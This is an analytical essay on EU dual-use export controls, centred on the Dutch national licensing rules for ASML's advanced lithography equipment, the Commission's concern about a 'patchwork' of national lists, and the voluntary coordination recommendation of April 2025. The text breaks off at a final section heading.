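# The EU Economic Security Strategy, the Dutch controls on ASML and the coordination of export controls

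## National control lists and the Dutch rules on chipmaking machines

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The EU keeps a common list of what needs a licence, and each of the 27 member states decides whether to grant one. In 2023 the Netherlands added its own licence requirement for advanced chipmaking machines, most of which come from the Dutch company ASML, because no EU or wider international rule covered them.

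Officials disagree about what other member states should learn from the Dutch case. It may be a template, since the government saw a risk in a technology that Dutch industry dominates, found a legal basis in EU law and had a rule in force less than six months after announcing it. It may equally be a warning, because the rule applied in only one of 27 member states and left a mid-sized country to deal with Washington and Beijing largely on its own. The European Commission has leaned towards the second view, complaining of a "patchwork" of national controls. The Dutch government set out its own ideas on voluntary coordination in a non-paper (an informal position paper) in March 2024.

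### The common list and who decides

A dual-use item is a good, software or technology with both civil and military uses. The Dutch government's annual report on export controls, *Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2024*, gives the example of an industrial mixing machine that can also be used in a chemical weapons plant. The European Union (2021) governs exports of such items through Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation. Under its central rule, Article 3, anyone who exports an item listed in Annex I from any member state needs a licence.

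The EU copies most of the items in Annex I from the lists of multilateral regimes, which are groups of states that agree by consensus on what to control. The regimes are voluntary, but Annex I makes their lists binding law across the EU. The relevant regime for chipmaking equipment is the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Dutch government says it prefers this route because common rules make it harder to divert goods through a country with laxer ones, and prevent companies in one country from losing business to competitors in another.

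Member states still issue the export licences. Under Article 12, an exporter applies to the authority of the member state where it is established, and the licence is valid throughout the EU's customs territory. In the Netherlands, the application goes to the CDIU, an office of Dutch Customs that works under the foreign ministry's supervision and refers politically sensitive cases to the ministry. Under Article 15, authorities must weigh "all relevant considerations", including international commitments, national foreign and security policy, the intended end use and the risk of diversion. These criteria are broad enough that two authorities could assess the same application differently without either breaking the law.

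The Wassenaar Arrangement's weakness is that updates to its control list require consensus. Russia is a member and, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, has vetoed updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Technologies that became sensitive after that could not reliably be added to Annex I through the Arrangement.

### Controlling an item outside Annex I

The Dual-Use Regulation gives member states three tools for unlisted items, and they differ mainly in whom they bind.

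A catch-all control under Article 4 applies to one exporter at a time. The authority informs a company that a particular unlisted item is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction and their missiles, for military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts in military goods that someone exported illegally. The company then needs a licence to export the item. An exporter who already knows of such a use must report it, and a member state may extend the licence requirement to exporters who have grounds to suspect one. The Netherlands had not done so, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026). The catch-all works for a suspicious order for a pump but is poorly suited to sales to a chip factory, because a factory can make phone processors and military components on the same equipment, and nobody can say at the time of sale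 which it will make.

A national control list under Article 9 binds every exporter of the listed item in the state that adopts it. A member state may adopt one for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, or human rights. It must notify the Commission and the other member states without delay and give its precise reasons, and the Commission must publish the measure. Article 9 does not require anyone else's consent. Nineteen of the 27 member states reported some Article 9 measure in May 2026, but fewer keep a working list. Bulgaria's entry, for example, records only that its Council of Ministers may impose such controls, while Germany's lists cryogenic coolers, etching equipment and quantum computers over several pages.

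Article 10 lets one member state rely on another's published control list. National restrictions on unlisted items predate the 2021 regulation, but Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) describes the regulation as making them "transmissible". That slightly overstates the effect, because a Dutch listing creates a licence requirement in Germany only if the German authority also informs the exporter that the items are or may be intended for uses of concern to public security or human rights. In practice, Article 10 therefore looks much like a catch-all control with broader grounds, triggered by a foreign list.

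The Dutch rule forbids unlicensed export *from the Netherlands*, so it does not apply if the German owner of a used lithography machine in a German factory sells it to a buyer in China. Germany could stop the sale with its own control list or by contacting the owner under Article 10, but German officials would have to notice the sale first. The law provides better coverage when a Dutch company ships a new machine to Germany only to send it onward. Article 11 allows a member state to require a licence for the transfer itself if the final destination is outside the EU and nobody will process the item on the way.

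### What ASML makes and what Washington wanted

ASML, based in Veldhoven, makes lithography machines, which use light to print a circuit's pattern onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. It is the only company that makes lithography machines using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which chipmakers need for the most advanced chips, including leading AI processors. Liboreiro's *Dutch curb on microchip tech exports for China could become EU-wide* put the price of an EUV machine at €150 million. ASML says its EUV machines have been restricted since 2019.

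The 2023 dispute concerned an older technology, DUV immersion lithography, which prints with deep ultraviolet light through water. A chipmaker that cannot buy EUV machines can still print very fine features with DUV by exposing the same layer of the chip several times, provided each exposure aligns almost exactly with the last. A ban on EUV alone therefore slows a determined chipmaker but does not prevent it from printing these features.

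On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. But American companies do not make the lithography machines. According to an analysis on JD Supra, the Netherlands and Japan dominate that market, and their companies could have invested to fill the gap left by the American rules. The analysis includes a guess that the US measures could have set China's industry back by a decade, and that Dutch and Japanese help might have cut this to a couple of years. That possibility explains why Washington wanted both allies to adopt similar restrictions. The National Law Review describes months of talks in which US officials tried to persuade them to do so. By the end of February 2023 the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) had cited a newspaper report that the two had agreed, although the responsible Japanese ministry had announced nothing.

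### The letter of March 2023

Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch minister for foreign trade, told parliament of the plan in a letter on 8 March 2023, published in the parliamentary series *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). She named three strategic goals: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable end uses such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction, to prevent undesirable long-term strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Officials would weigh each licence application against all three. The new controls would cover very specific technologies in which the Netherlands leads, such as the most advanced DUV immersion lithography and deposition (laying thin films of material on a wafer).

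Schreinemacher wrote that she would have preferred multilateral controls, because they work best, and that the Netherlands would submit proposals to the Wassenaar Arrangement. She added that consensus was unlikely because Russia could block the proposals, so the government would pursue a national list in parallel.

She acknowledged that Article 10 might deliver little. Other member states could adopt the Dutch requirement, but only a few countries have this equipment, and most member states would see no immediate reason to control something they do not make. Nobody had ever used the provision. The government had been seeking support in Brussels and other capitals, and would continue to do so, to embed the list in Europe as well as possible.

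Two days later Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commission vice-president responsible for trade, took up that last point. He told reporters in Stockholm that export controls were a national decision, but that this one could possibly be brought to EU level and the Dutch had indicated an interest. He expected discussions with the other member states that have advanced semiconductor manufacturing. Liboreiro noted that Dombrovskis did not specify how this would work. Dombrovskis also named China, which Schreinemacher had avoided doing in her letter.

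In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), ASML said it expected to need licences for its most advanced immersion DUV systems but expected no material effect on its finances. It interpreted "most advanced" as the NXT:2000i and its successors, according to the Internet Governance Project's *New Dutch semiconductor export controls, a global regime grows* (2023).

### What the regulation lists

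Schreinemacher signed the rule itself on 23 June 2023. It appeared in the government gazette, the Staatscourant, a week later as the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) and took effect on 1 September. Its annex is short:

- EUV pellicles (the thin membranes that keep dust off the pattern) and the equipment to make them
- certain lithography machines
- three kinds of deposition equipment, for the metals that set a transistor's switching voltage, for crystalline layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, and for insulation in gaps under 25 nanometres wide
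- the related software and technology

The lithography entry shows how finely a government can draw such a line. It covers a machine with a light source of 193 nanometres or longer if the machine meets two conditions. One is a resolution of 45 nanometres or less, which the annex defines by a formula:

resolution = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. With 193-nanometre light, a resolution of 45 nanometres requires an aperture of about 1.07. A lens that works in air cannot exceed 1, so in effect only immersion machines, which use water to raise that limit, meet the condition. At their typical aperture of 1.35, the formula gives a resolution of about 36 nanometres.

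The other condition separates newer immersion machines from older ones. It concerns "dedicated chuck overlay", the accuracy with which a machine aligns a new pattern to one it has already printed on the wafer. A machine needs a licence if its overlay is 1.50 nanometres or less. Repeated exposure depends on this accuracy, so the threshold follows the military concern fairly closely, if advanced chips are the concern.

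The government expected 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year after that, with running costs to companies of at most €54,000 a year. The cost estimate covers only paperwork, and a refused sale costs far more. The rule requires a licence for exports to every destination outside the EU, including Taiwan as well as China. The Dutch government acknowledges that the national rules carry no reporting duty like the one in the Dual-Use Regulation, so outsiders cannot easily see how officials use the power. Parliament has had to ask for information, and in February 2024 the minister was answering questions about the withdrawal of an ASML licence.

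The Dutch entries carried codes in the style of Annex I, such as 3B001.f.4, although Annex I had no such entries. Baker McKenzie (2023) pointed this out and also mentioned press reports that the Dutch had drafted the controls with later EU-wide adoption in mind, which could explain the codes.

### The extensions, and the move into Annex I

On 7 September 2024 the Netherlands extended its lithography controls to machines with an overlay of more than 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. The gazette notice, a *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), names no models, but the range covers ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML had previously applied to the US government for licences to ship these two machines, and from that date it applied to the Dutch government instead. The Dutch government expected only nine extra applications at first and five a year afterwards.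 Reinette Klever, then trade minister, said in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that technological advances had increased the security risks of exporting this equipment. Her ministry stressed that the measure was not an export ban and that it would judge each application separately.

The same notice moved the Dutch list to a separate series of codes, so 3B001.f.4 became 3B801.f.5. An update of Annex I in September 2023 had used some of the codes that the Dutch had chosen for their own entries, which confused companies and officials. Small problems like this are typical when a national list runs beside a common one without coordination.

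A second national list, for other sensitive technologies including quantum computers, followed on 1 December 2024. From 1 April 2025, a further *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) extended the chip equipment list well beyond lithography. It added inspection systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller, instruments that measure alignment to within half a nanometre, more deposition tools and some cleaning equipment. It also added software for optimising the patterns on DUV masks, and any equipment that raises the hourly output of a listed lithography machine by 1% or more, which extended the controls to improvements to machines that customers already own.

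The largest change since then came on 8 September 2025, when the Commission adopted an update of Annex I that took over much of what the Dutch controlled nationally. The update took effect on 15 November. The Netherlands withdrew its second list and shortened the first through a *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). Every member state now requires a licence for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, the core of the 2023 rule, under the code 3B501.f.1.b. Customs converted the existing Dutch licences on its own initiative. Machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres stayed on the national list, as did the inspection and measuring equipment.

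Part of the Dutch rule reached EU level a little over two years after it took effect, and the rest is still national. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) reports that the new compilation the Commission published in July 2026 covers lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. The Finnish list concerns high-performance chips such as the graphics processors used for AI.

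### Dutch security or American pressure

The Dutch government has always presented these measures as its own. In its June 2023 announcement, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, it called the step "country-neutral" and said that the country's unique position brings extra responsibility. According to the notes to the regulation, advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to weapons systems, so officials need to know the end user before a machine is exported.

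Many observers disagreed. WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023) noted that people in the trade had long expected Dutch and Japanese rules to mirror the American ones. Liboreiro wrote that months of lobbying had succeeded. The Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of having "coerced or courted some countries", though it could be expected to say this whether or not it was true.

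The ministers' stated reasons are weaker evidence of their motives than they look. Article 9 lists public security and human rights as grounds for controls, but not a request from an ally, so the ministers would have had to give much the same explanation whatever their motives. The March letter cited strategic dependencies and technological leadership, but the notes to the June regulation mention neither. Those notes rely on military use and public security, with one vague sentence about other long-term implications for the Netherlands "and allies". Lawyers may have removed the other arguments to fit the legal basis.

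The sequence of events does not by itself prove US pressure, since two governments can have the same concern about the same machines. But Schreinemacher wrote that talks with international partners had also shown the need for national measures, and the 2024 extension covered machines that Washington was already licensing. Most likely, the United States decided the timing and much of the scope, and Dutch officials shared enough of the concern to defend the result as their own. The 2024 extension also gave The Hague back a decision it had been losing. The agreement between the two governments has limits, however. In November 2026, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act, a US bill against ASML's business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

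## The argument that national controls create a patchwork

The European Commission's *European Economic Security Strategy* (2023) came out on 20 June 2023, more than three months after Schreinemacher told the Dutch parliament about her plan and three days before she signed the regulation. The strategy therefore did not prompt the Dutch controls. Her plan may have influenced the strategy, because the Commission already treated national restrictions on chipmaking equipment as a problem it needed to address.

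The Commission wrote the strategy with the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs. They wanted to reduce the risks of an open economy without closing it, and they set three priorities: promoting the EU's competitiveness, protecting it from economic security risks, and partnering with countries that share its concerns. They named four kinds of risk:

- failures in supply chains, including energy supply
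- physical and cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, such as pipelines and undersea cables
- leakage of sensitive technology, especially where it could strengthen another country's military or intelligence services
- economic coercion, in which another country uses trade or investment to force a change of policy

Export controls mainly address technology leakage. The Commission acknowledged that decisions on them were "mainly in the hands of the Member States". It observed that some member states and other countries had tightened their own controls, for example on equipment for advanced chips and quantum computing. It did not name the Netherlands or Spain, although Spain had adopted a list covering quantum computers about three weeks earlier. It warned that an "uncoordinated proliferation of national controls" would create loopholes and damage the single market, and promised a proposal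 by the end of the year.

The European Commission published its *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) on 24 January 2024, a few weeks late. It was a discussion document and changed no law. In it, the Commission wrote of the risk of a "patchwork" and named the Netherlands, Spain, Lithuania and Finland.

### What the four countries had done

Spain's list of May 2023 covered quantum computers, some 3D-printing equipment and several tools for making and inspecting chips. The Dutch list followed in June. By November 2023, Finland had only opened a public consultation on a draft list. By the time of the white paper, the Commission had received three national lists for coordination, so it was describing a trend more than an established patchwork.

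Lithuania, by contrast, banned exports of goods by customs category, including ball bearings, telephones and lenses, to limit Russia's ability to wage war in Ukraine. The ban applies at Lithuania's road crossings with non-EU countries, according to the May 2026 information note in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Information on measures adopted by Member States*. Portugal has no such crossings and would gain nothing by copying the ban, so this kind of difference between two member states harms neither.

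Differences over the same goods are harder to defend, and the national lists contain better examples than the Commission gave. Spain's 2023 list uses the code 3B1901 for a scanning electron microscope for imaging chips and 3B1902 for dry-etching equipment. Germany's entry in the information note puts dry-etching equipment under 3B1901k and the microscopes under 3B1903. Germany also exempts exports to a group of close partners that includes the United States and Japan, whereas the Spanish list applied to every destination outside the EU unless otherwise stated in an entry. Going by the two lists, an etching machine bound for Japan needed a licence if it left from Spain but not if it left from Germany.

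### The Commission's premises

The argument starts with Russia, which as a member can veto new entries in three of the multilateral regimes, including the Wassenaar Arrangement. The European Commission wrote only that Russia "is reported to be" obstructing them. For its claim about emerging technologies at Wassenaar, it relied on testimony that Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, gave to a Senate committee in 2023. The regimes still agreed on enough in 2023 for the Commission to add nuclear equipment, toxins, chemical precursors and noise reduction equipment to Annex I in 2024, according to its report *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026).

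The Commission inferred from this that member states act alone because the regimes are deadlocked. That is true of the Netherlands, since Schreinemacher gave the likely Russian veto as her reason for a national list. It does not explain Lithuania's ban, which was a response to a nearby war and which Lithuania would probably have wanted even if Wassenaar had worked perfectly.

The Commission also complained that a member state need not consult anyone before it adopts a control list. It had good reason to object, because if a non-EU country challenges a Dutch or Spanish control at the World Trade Organization, the Commission has to defend it on behalf of the whole EU, and companies elsewhere in the EU may suffer from any retaliation. But it gave no example of a state surprising its neighbours. The Dutch had announced their plan months in advance, and Finland published its draft for comment.

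The Commission also argued that nobody can know who will follow a published list, and that the first state "will not know" whether others have taken up its control. The latter claim is slightly too strong, because Article 10 requires a state that refuses a licence on the basis of another's list to tell all the others, and one that merely imposes the licence requirement to tell them "where appropriate". But a state need not report that it has decided to do nothing or has granted a licence.

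Finally, some member states' laws do not let them adopt a public rule under Article 10. Their officials have to write to each exporter privately, and may miss exporters they don't know about. Much of this limitation comes from Article 10's own requirement that the authority inform the exporter, although the Commission presented it as a limitation of national law. A public notice to all exporters might satisfy that requirement, but a state that wants a general rule would be safer copying the foreign list into its own list under Article 9, if its law provides for one.

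### The Spanish exporter

The Commission's most concrete point is that differing national controls allow what it called "forum shopping". A Spanish exporter may be barred from selling a product directly to a non-EU country but free to sell it to a customer in another member state that has no such control. The customer can then export it legally.

Suppose Spain refuses a licence to export an etching machine on its 2023 list to a chip factory in China. The Spanish company instead sells the machine to a trader in Portugal, which needs no licence because goods move freely within the single market. The trader then signs a contract with the factory and becomes the exporter, which makes Portugal responsible for licensing. Portugal still reported no Article 9 measures in 2026, so the trader needs no licence unless the machine is in Annex I. Portuguese officials could still require one under Article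 10 by notifying the trader, if they heard about the deal before the machine left.

The Commission's example leaves out Article 11, which covers licences for transfers within the EU. According to the text of the regulation on Lexaris, an online collection of laws, the seller or the authority must know at the time of the transfer that the final destination is outside the EU. If the Spanish company knows about the Chinese factory, Article 11 would allow Spain to stop the machine before it reached Portugal, but Spain has not given itself this power. Thirteen member states, including the Netherlands and Germany, reported in May 2026 that they had done so, and Belgium had done so in part. The Commission's example therefore depends partly on a gap that Spain could close on its own.

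Part of the gap would remain. The condition about knowledge is not met if a Portuguese trader does not disclose the final buyer, or finds one only a year later. Member states may not enforce Article 11 with checks at internal borders. Sellers must state on their invoices and contracts that Annex I items need a licence for export from the EU, but this duty does not cover items that are only on a national list. An honest buyer of a machine on such a list may therefore never learn that another member state considers it sensitive.

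### When one company makes the machine

Rerouting is much harder for ASML's machines. A chip factory also needs someone to install the machine, software to run it and technical help to keep it working. *First EU autonomous controls on the export of dual-use items*, by ESU, a research unit at the University of Liège, notes that the Dutch list of 2023 covered software and technology for using the listed machines as well as the machines themselves. A reseller in Germany could perhaps ship a used machine to China, but ASML in Veldhoven would still need a Dutch licence to send the customer the software or know-how for it. A buyer has to order a new machine from ASML, which will usually know where it is going.

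The Commission also worried that companies in a member state with controls would lose business to competitors in one without them, and that governments might therefore hold back from adopting controls. This concern does not apply to a product with only one European maker. Dutch controls may lead a Chinese customer to buy from a Japanese supplier, but not from one in France or Italy.

Finland's controls on high-performance chips better illustrate the Commission's case. The chips are small, and a buyer who cannot get them from a Finnish distributor can try one in another member state, so a Finnish control on its own may do little more than move the sale. The etching equipment and quantum computers that Spain controls probably fall in between, since Germany also thought it worthwhile to control both.

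The patchwork argument is strongest for goods that many companies make or resell, and the Dutch controls on ASML, the best-known national controls in the EU, are a poor example of it. The Commission had other reasons to worry about the Dutch case that do not depend on leaks within the single market, particularly the pressure that larger powers can put on a single member state.

### Who has followed the Dutch and Spanish lists

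Article 10 controls first became possible on 20 October 2023, when the Commission published a compilation of national control lists containing those of Spain and the Netherlands. Article 9 requires the Commission to publish such lists "without delay" and in all official languages, but it published the compilation nearly five months after Spain adopted its list and seven weeks after the Dutch rule took effect.

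Early reactions were favourable. Agence Europe's *EU allows Member States to pool export control lists* (2023) described the compilation as a step towards better coordination. ESU went further and called the two lists the EU's first autonomous controls, although neither applied automatically outside the country that adopted it. Three months later, the Commission cited the same mechanism as evidence of "potentially important shortcomings".

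The European Commission wrote in the white paper that a majority of member states were applying the published lists as catch-all controls or planned to. It did not name them, and those that planned to may not have done so. In 2024 it adapted its electronic system so that member states could notify it of Article 10 controls and exchange information about them voluntarily. It described these functions in its 2026 report but did not say which states had used them. The information note has tables for many provisions of the regulation but none for Article 10. Officials with access to the system may know which states have followed the Dutch list, but exporters cannot look this up.

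This supports the Commission's complaint about transparency, but the Commission could partly remedy the problem itself. The regulation does not require the information note to cover catch-all controls under Article 4 either, yet the Commission and the member states chose to include them to help exporters. They could do the same for Article 10.

Member states have few lists to follow. The Commission revised the compilation in September 2024, and the July 2026 version that Lester described still had only three lists. Germany and France were missing, although both had notified controls on quantum computers and chip-related equipment. The reason seems to be that the Commission distinguishes "national measures", which it publishes in the information note, from "national control lists", which go into the compilation. Officials were already discussing this distinction in 2022, according to the European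 Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). On the Commission's reading, other states can impose Article 10 controls only on the basis of the compilation, so they cannot use Article 10 to rely on Germany's several pages of entries.

### The four proposals

The European Commission proposed four responses in the white paper:

- **A wider Annex I.** The EU would add items that member states had supported in the multilateral regimes but that Russia or others had blocked. It could do this through ordinary legislation or, if member states confirmed that they had made international commitments on the items, through a delegated act.
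- **A political forum.** Senior officials from the member states and the Commission would discuss export controls and prepare common positions.
- **A recommendation on national lists.** Member states would show each other and the Commission their draft lists before adopting them, and the others could comment. This would be voluntary.
- **An earlier evaluation of the Dual-Use Regulation.** The Commission would begin in the first quarter of 2025 instead of between 2026 and 2028.

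Of these, only listing the machine in Annex I would stop the Spanish exporter from shipping it through Portugal, because Annex I items need a licence in all 27 member states. Advance notice of a national list gives Portugal time to adopt the same control but does not oblige it to.

The Commission held a public consultation on the white paper from February to April 2024 and received 23 replies. That is few compared with the more than 12,000 exporters using the EU's general licences that year, though a single trade association can speak for hundreds of companies. Companies' interests also differ. A company that already faces a national control gains if its competitors in other member states face it too, but those competitors would rather avoid it. Both would benefit from codes that mean the same thing across member states.

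### Trade policy or national security

A dispute about who has the power to decide lies behind the technical arguments. Export controls concern both trade policy and national security. Trade policy belongs to the EU, and member states may legislate on it only where the EU authorises them to, but national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

The Commission cited two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice from 17 October 1995. In *Leifer*, the Court held that rules restricting exports fall under the common trade policy even when the goods are dual-use items. In *Werner*, it held that having foreign policy or security aims does not take a measure outside that policy. On this view, a member state can adopt a national control list because Article 9 allows it to, and EU legislators could attach more conditions to that permission.

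The member states' ministers responded in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), which they approved in May. They insisted that national controls "remain a Member State competence" and a means of addressing national security concerns. They discussed the proposals "without necessarily agreeing" with the Commission's analysis of the international system, and they did not use the word "patchwork".

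The Commission has the stronger legal argument about who has authority over export controls, since Council conclusions cannot overrule the Court. But the two judgments do not settle how much freedom the EU should leave to member states, and the Council would have to agree to any amendment to Article 9. The Commission had also weakened its own position when Dombrovskis called the Dutch decision a national one and when, a few months later, it described the implementation of export controls as "a national prerogative" in the 2023 strategy.

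The Council of the European Union gave the four proposals a mixed reception. It rejected ordinary legislation as a way to add blocked items to Annex I, and asked the Commission to study with member states whether a delegated act could add them temporarily. It saw no need for a new forum because it already had a working party on dual-use goods that could meet at a higher level when necessary. It took note of the earlier date for the evaluation but said that applying the existing regulation should come first.

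The Council was most supportive of the recommendation on national lists, but with conditions. Coordination must not stop a member state from acting on a security concern, and it should respect differences between legal systems and avoid unnecessary paperwork. The Commission had planned to adopt the recommendation itself, but the Council expected "the Commission and the Council" to adopt it. The Council also wanted it to take account of member states' suggestions, which the Dutch had begun to circulate in March.

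## The Dutch proposal for voluntary coordination

The Dutch government's *Non-paper for improved EU coordination on export controls* proposes that governments talk to each other earlier, and draws on Dutch experience with the chip equipment list. The Dutch shared the Commission's wish to avoid fragmented national controls, but they did not want to amend the Dual-Use Regulation or question "the existing competencies at its core".

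Techzine's *ASML turmoil drives Netherlands to better EU coordination on exports*, citing Bloomberg, attributed the proposal to disagreement over ASML's sales and to American pressure. The cabinet told parliament that member states had been discussing Articles 9 and 10 long before the white paper. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of Proceedings of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods* (2023) supports the cabinet's timeline, since it shows that officials discussed publishing national lists in July 2023. Both accounts can be true, because American pressure had helped produce the list from which the Dutch were now drawing lessons.

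### From questionnaire to customs

The Dutch proposed steps for four phases in the life of a national list. In the orientation phase, a government considering a list sends a questionnaire to the member states in the item's supply chain. The questionnaire describes the security problem, the planned scope, the likely effects on industry at home and elsewhere in the EU, and any related proposal in a multilateral regime. The other governments reply with their view of the plan. They can either follow its progress or become a "co-sponsor".

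If Germany had co-sponsored the 2023 Dutch list and adopted the same entries, its own rule would have covered used machines in German factories. But the questionnaire goes only to states in the supply chain, and Portugal, where the trader in the rerouting example is based, might not be one of them.

During the design phase, the government regularly updates all other member states, so that they can consider a list of their own and consult their customs authorities. The Dutch also thought this was the right time to coordinate control codes. They had reason to, because an update of Annex I had already taken some of the codes on the Dutch list.

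The Dutch doubted that the existing channels were confidential enough for these exchanges: the Council's working party on dual-use goods, the Dual-Use Coordination Group (experts from the member states and the Commission, chaired by the Commission) and the EU's electronic system for export control authorities. A leak could give buyers time to stock up before a control took effect. The doubt about the working party is a little surprising, because the mandate that the Council revised in 2023 allows it to meet in a secured environment and handle documents classified up to EU SECRET. The Dutch may have been thinking of its ordinary meetings.

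When the government publishes the control, it shares an English translation and, if it wishes, its press releases, notes for industry and instructions to customs. The other member states say whether they intend to act under Article 9 or 10, or to do nothing. These replies would address one of the Commission's better complaints, that a state does not have to tell anyone when it decides against a control.

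For the last phase, implementation and enforcement, the Dutch acknowledged that other states have no legal duty to enforce the list, but considered it necessary to prevent exporters elsewhere from circumventing it. They proposed only that the other states tell the first state how they had informed their customs authorities. The cabinet later told parliament that a member state's export control capacity largely reflects the size of its dual-use industry. Exporters seeking to avoid the controls may therefore be drawn to states with little such industry, which may also be the least likely to notice the circumvention.

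The Dutch also supported senior meetings of directors-general or their deputies to fill the gap between technical talks in the working party and debates among politicians. A member state, such as the one holding the Council's rotating presidency, would chair the meetings, which would have no new decision-making powers.

### The cabinet and parliament

On 1 March, the trade minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, sent parliament the *Kabinetsappreciatie witboek over Exportcontrole* (2024), the Dutch government's assessment of the white paper. The cabinet broadly accepted the Commission's diagnosis, especially on national lists. It welcomed a recommendation on coordinating them, but wanted the Commission to issue it together with the Council and to respect differences in national procedures. It also saw potential in a senior forum, provided that the Council and not the Commission was at its centre.

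The Dutch cabinet had reservations about the Commission's reasoning, which cited the sanctions on Russia as proof that the EU could restrict exports quickly and uniformly. The cabinet replied that sanctions target the behaviour of particular countries or groups, while export controls are country-neutral and have a different legal basis. It did not regard speed as a goal in itself and warned against using EU coordination for emergency repairs. It also intended to hold the Commission to its promise in the 2023 strategy that better coordination would not transfer powers.

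Even so, the Netherlands was one of the governments more open to European coordination. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' internal memo *Kabinetsappreciatie Exportcontrole* (2024) placed it in a constructive group. Some other member states were critical of more European coordination in general and thought it too early to evaluate or revise a 2021 regulation.

Four parties in the lower house sent questions, and the cabinet's answers of 8 May appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024). GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, noted the cabinet's reluctance to give the Commission more powers and asked whether Europe needed more influence. The cabinet agreed that it did, but not that the Commission needed more powers. It said the regulation already let the Commission help member states share information and draw up guidelines.

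The conservative-liberal VVD wanted a guarantee that no powers would move to Brussels. The cabinet answered that a transfer would almost certainly require amending the regulation and that it saw no support for this among member states. D66, a more pro-European liberal party, would have preferred to centre the forum on the Commission. The cabinet described the Commission's role as "facilitating" and said that coordination begins and ends with the member states.

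NSC, a centrist party, asked the cabinet how often exporters engaged in forum shopping, the rerouting through other member states that the Commission had warned about. The cabinet replied that it knew of no cases, because there were still so few national lists, and that the proposals were meant to prevent a future problem. The patchwork argument therefore rested on a prediction, at least as far as the Dutch government could tell.

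NSC also asked how coordination would help member states protect themselves against the export controls of countries such as the United States and China. The cabinet replied that coordination was meant to keep the European system effective and competition fair, not to provide such protection. The European Commission had argued in the white paper that joint action would be a "counterweight" to pressure from allies that want matching controls and from the countries those controls affect. The cabinet may have been careful because no minister would gain by telling parliament that the country needed protection from the United States. But its reply left the Dutch proposal without an answer to the foreign pressure that had made the ASML case so difficult.

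### The recommendation of April 2025

The Dual-Use Coordination Group finished a draft recommendation on 6 November 2024. According to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of Proceedings of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods* (2025), the minutes of a meeting that December, the Commission expected both institutions to adopt it in February. The final text, the European Commission's *Recomendación (UE) 2025/683 de la Comisión* (2025) in its Spanish version, is dated 8 April 2025, and the Council approved its annex of practical guidance on 14 April. The recommendation is not binding, and agreeing on it took the EU more than fourteen months from the white paper.

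The Council of the EU's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on coordination of national control lists* (2025) uses the phrase "on a voluntary basis" in eight of its fifteen paragraphs. A government planning a national control list should tell the other governments and the Commission about the risk and the controls it is considering, and later send them a written draft. It should consider any comments they make but remains free to adopt the list. Where appropriate, lists should use objective technical parameters and control codes like those of the multilateral regimes. Lithuania's ban, which defines goods by customs category, would not easily meet that standard.

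The three texts compare as follows:

| | White paper (January 2024) | Dutch non-paper (March 2024) | Recommendation (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before adoption | To all member states and the Commission | First to states in the supply chain, then updates to all | To all member states and the Commission |
| Shared drafts | Implied, since others could comment on the planned list | Regular information about the draft | A written draft |
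| Commission's role | Comments or opinions | Facilitator | Comments and secure communications |
| Simultaneous adoption | Not proposed for national lists | Not proposed, though states could act jointly | An aim for states that design their lists together |
| Information on enforcement | Not proposed | How other states have informed their customs | How controls work in practice, including under Article 10 |
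| Confidential channels | Not discussed | Existing ones may be inadequate | Existing system and groups, with steps to ensure confidentiality |
| Binding force | None | None | None |

In the white paper, the Commission wanted to be able to issue an opinion when a list was likely to affect the security of several member states or the interests of the EU as a whole. The final text left out this power. A government can ignore an opinion too, but doing so is politically harder than ignoring a comment from one participant among many.

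The recommendation is also weaker than the Dutch proposal in some ways. It does not ask governments to say if they decide not to follow a list, or mention instructions to customs. Governments are to exchange written information through the electronic system, one of the three channels the Dutch had doubted.

### How much of it was Dutch

The resemblance between the non-paper and the recommendation suggests Dutch influence but does not prove it. The Netherlands was one of the first member states to use Article 9 of the 2021 regulation, and it gave the working party a presentation on how it designed and implemented its list. It also circulated the non-paper to every member state. The Dutch demand that the Council share responsibility for the recommendation reappeared in the Council's conclusions of May 2024.

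However, the cabinet had based that demand on the regulation, so any other government could have made the same demand independently. The governments that disliked EU coordination had their own reasons to remove the Commission's opinions. Simultaneous adoption, perhaps the most ambitious idea in the recommendation, is missing from the Dutch text.

The minutes of the later negotiations do not show that the Dutch wrote any of the recommendation's text. The December 2024 minutes and the Council of the EU's January 2025 minutes, which have the same title, mention the Netherlands in connection with other business, such as its plan to chair a Wassenaar expert group, but not in connection with the recommendation. The Dutch probably helped to set the terms of the discussion, because few others had relevant experience.

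### What became of the senior forum

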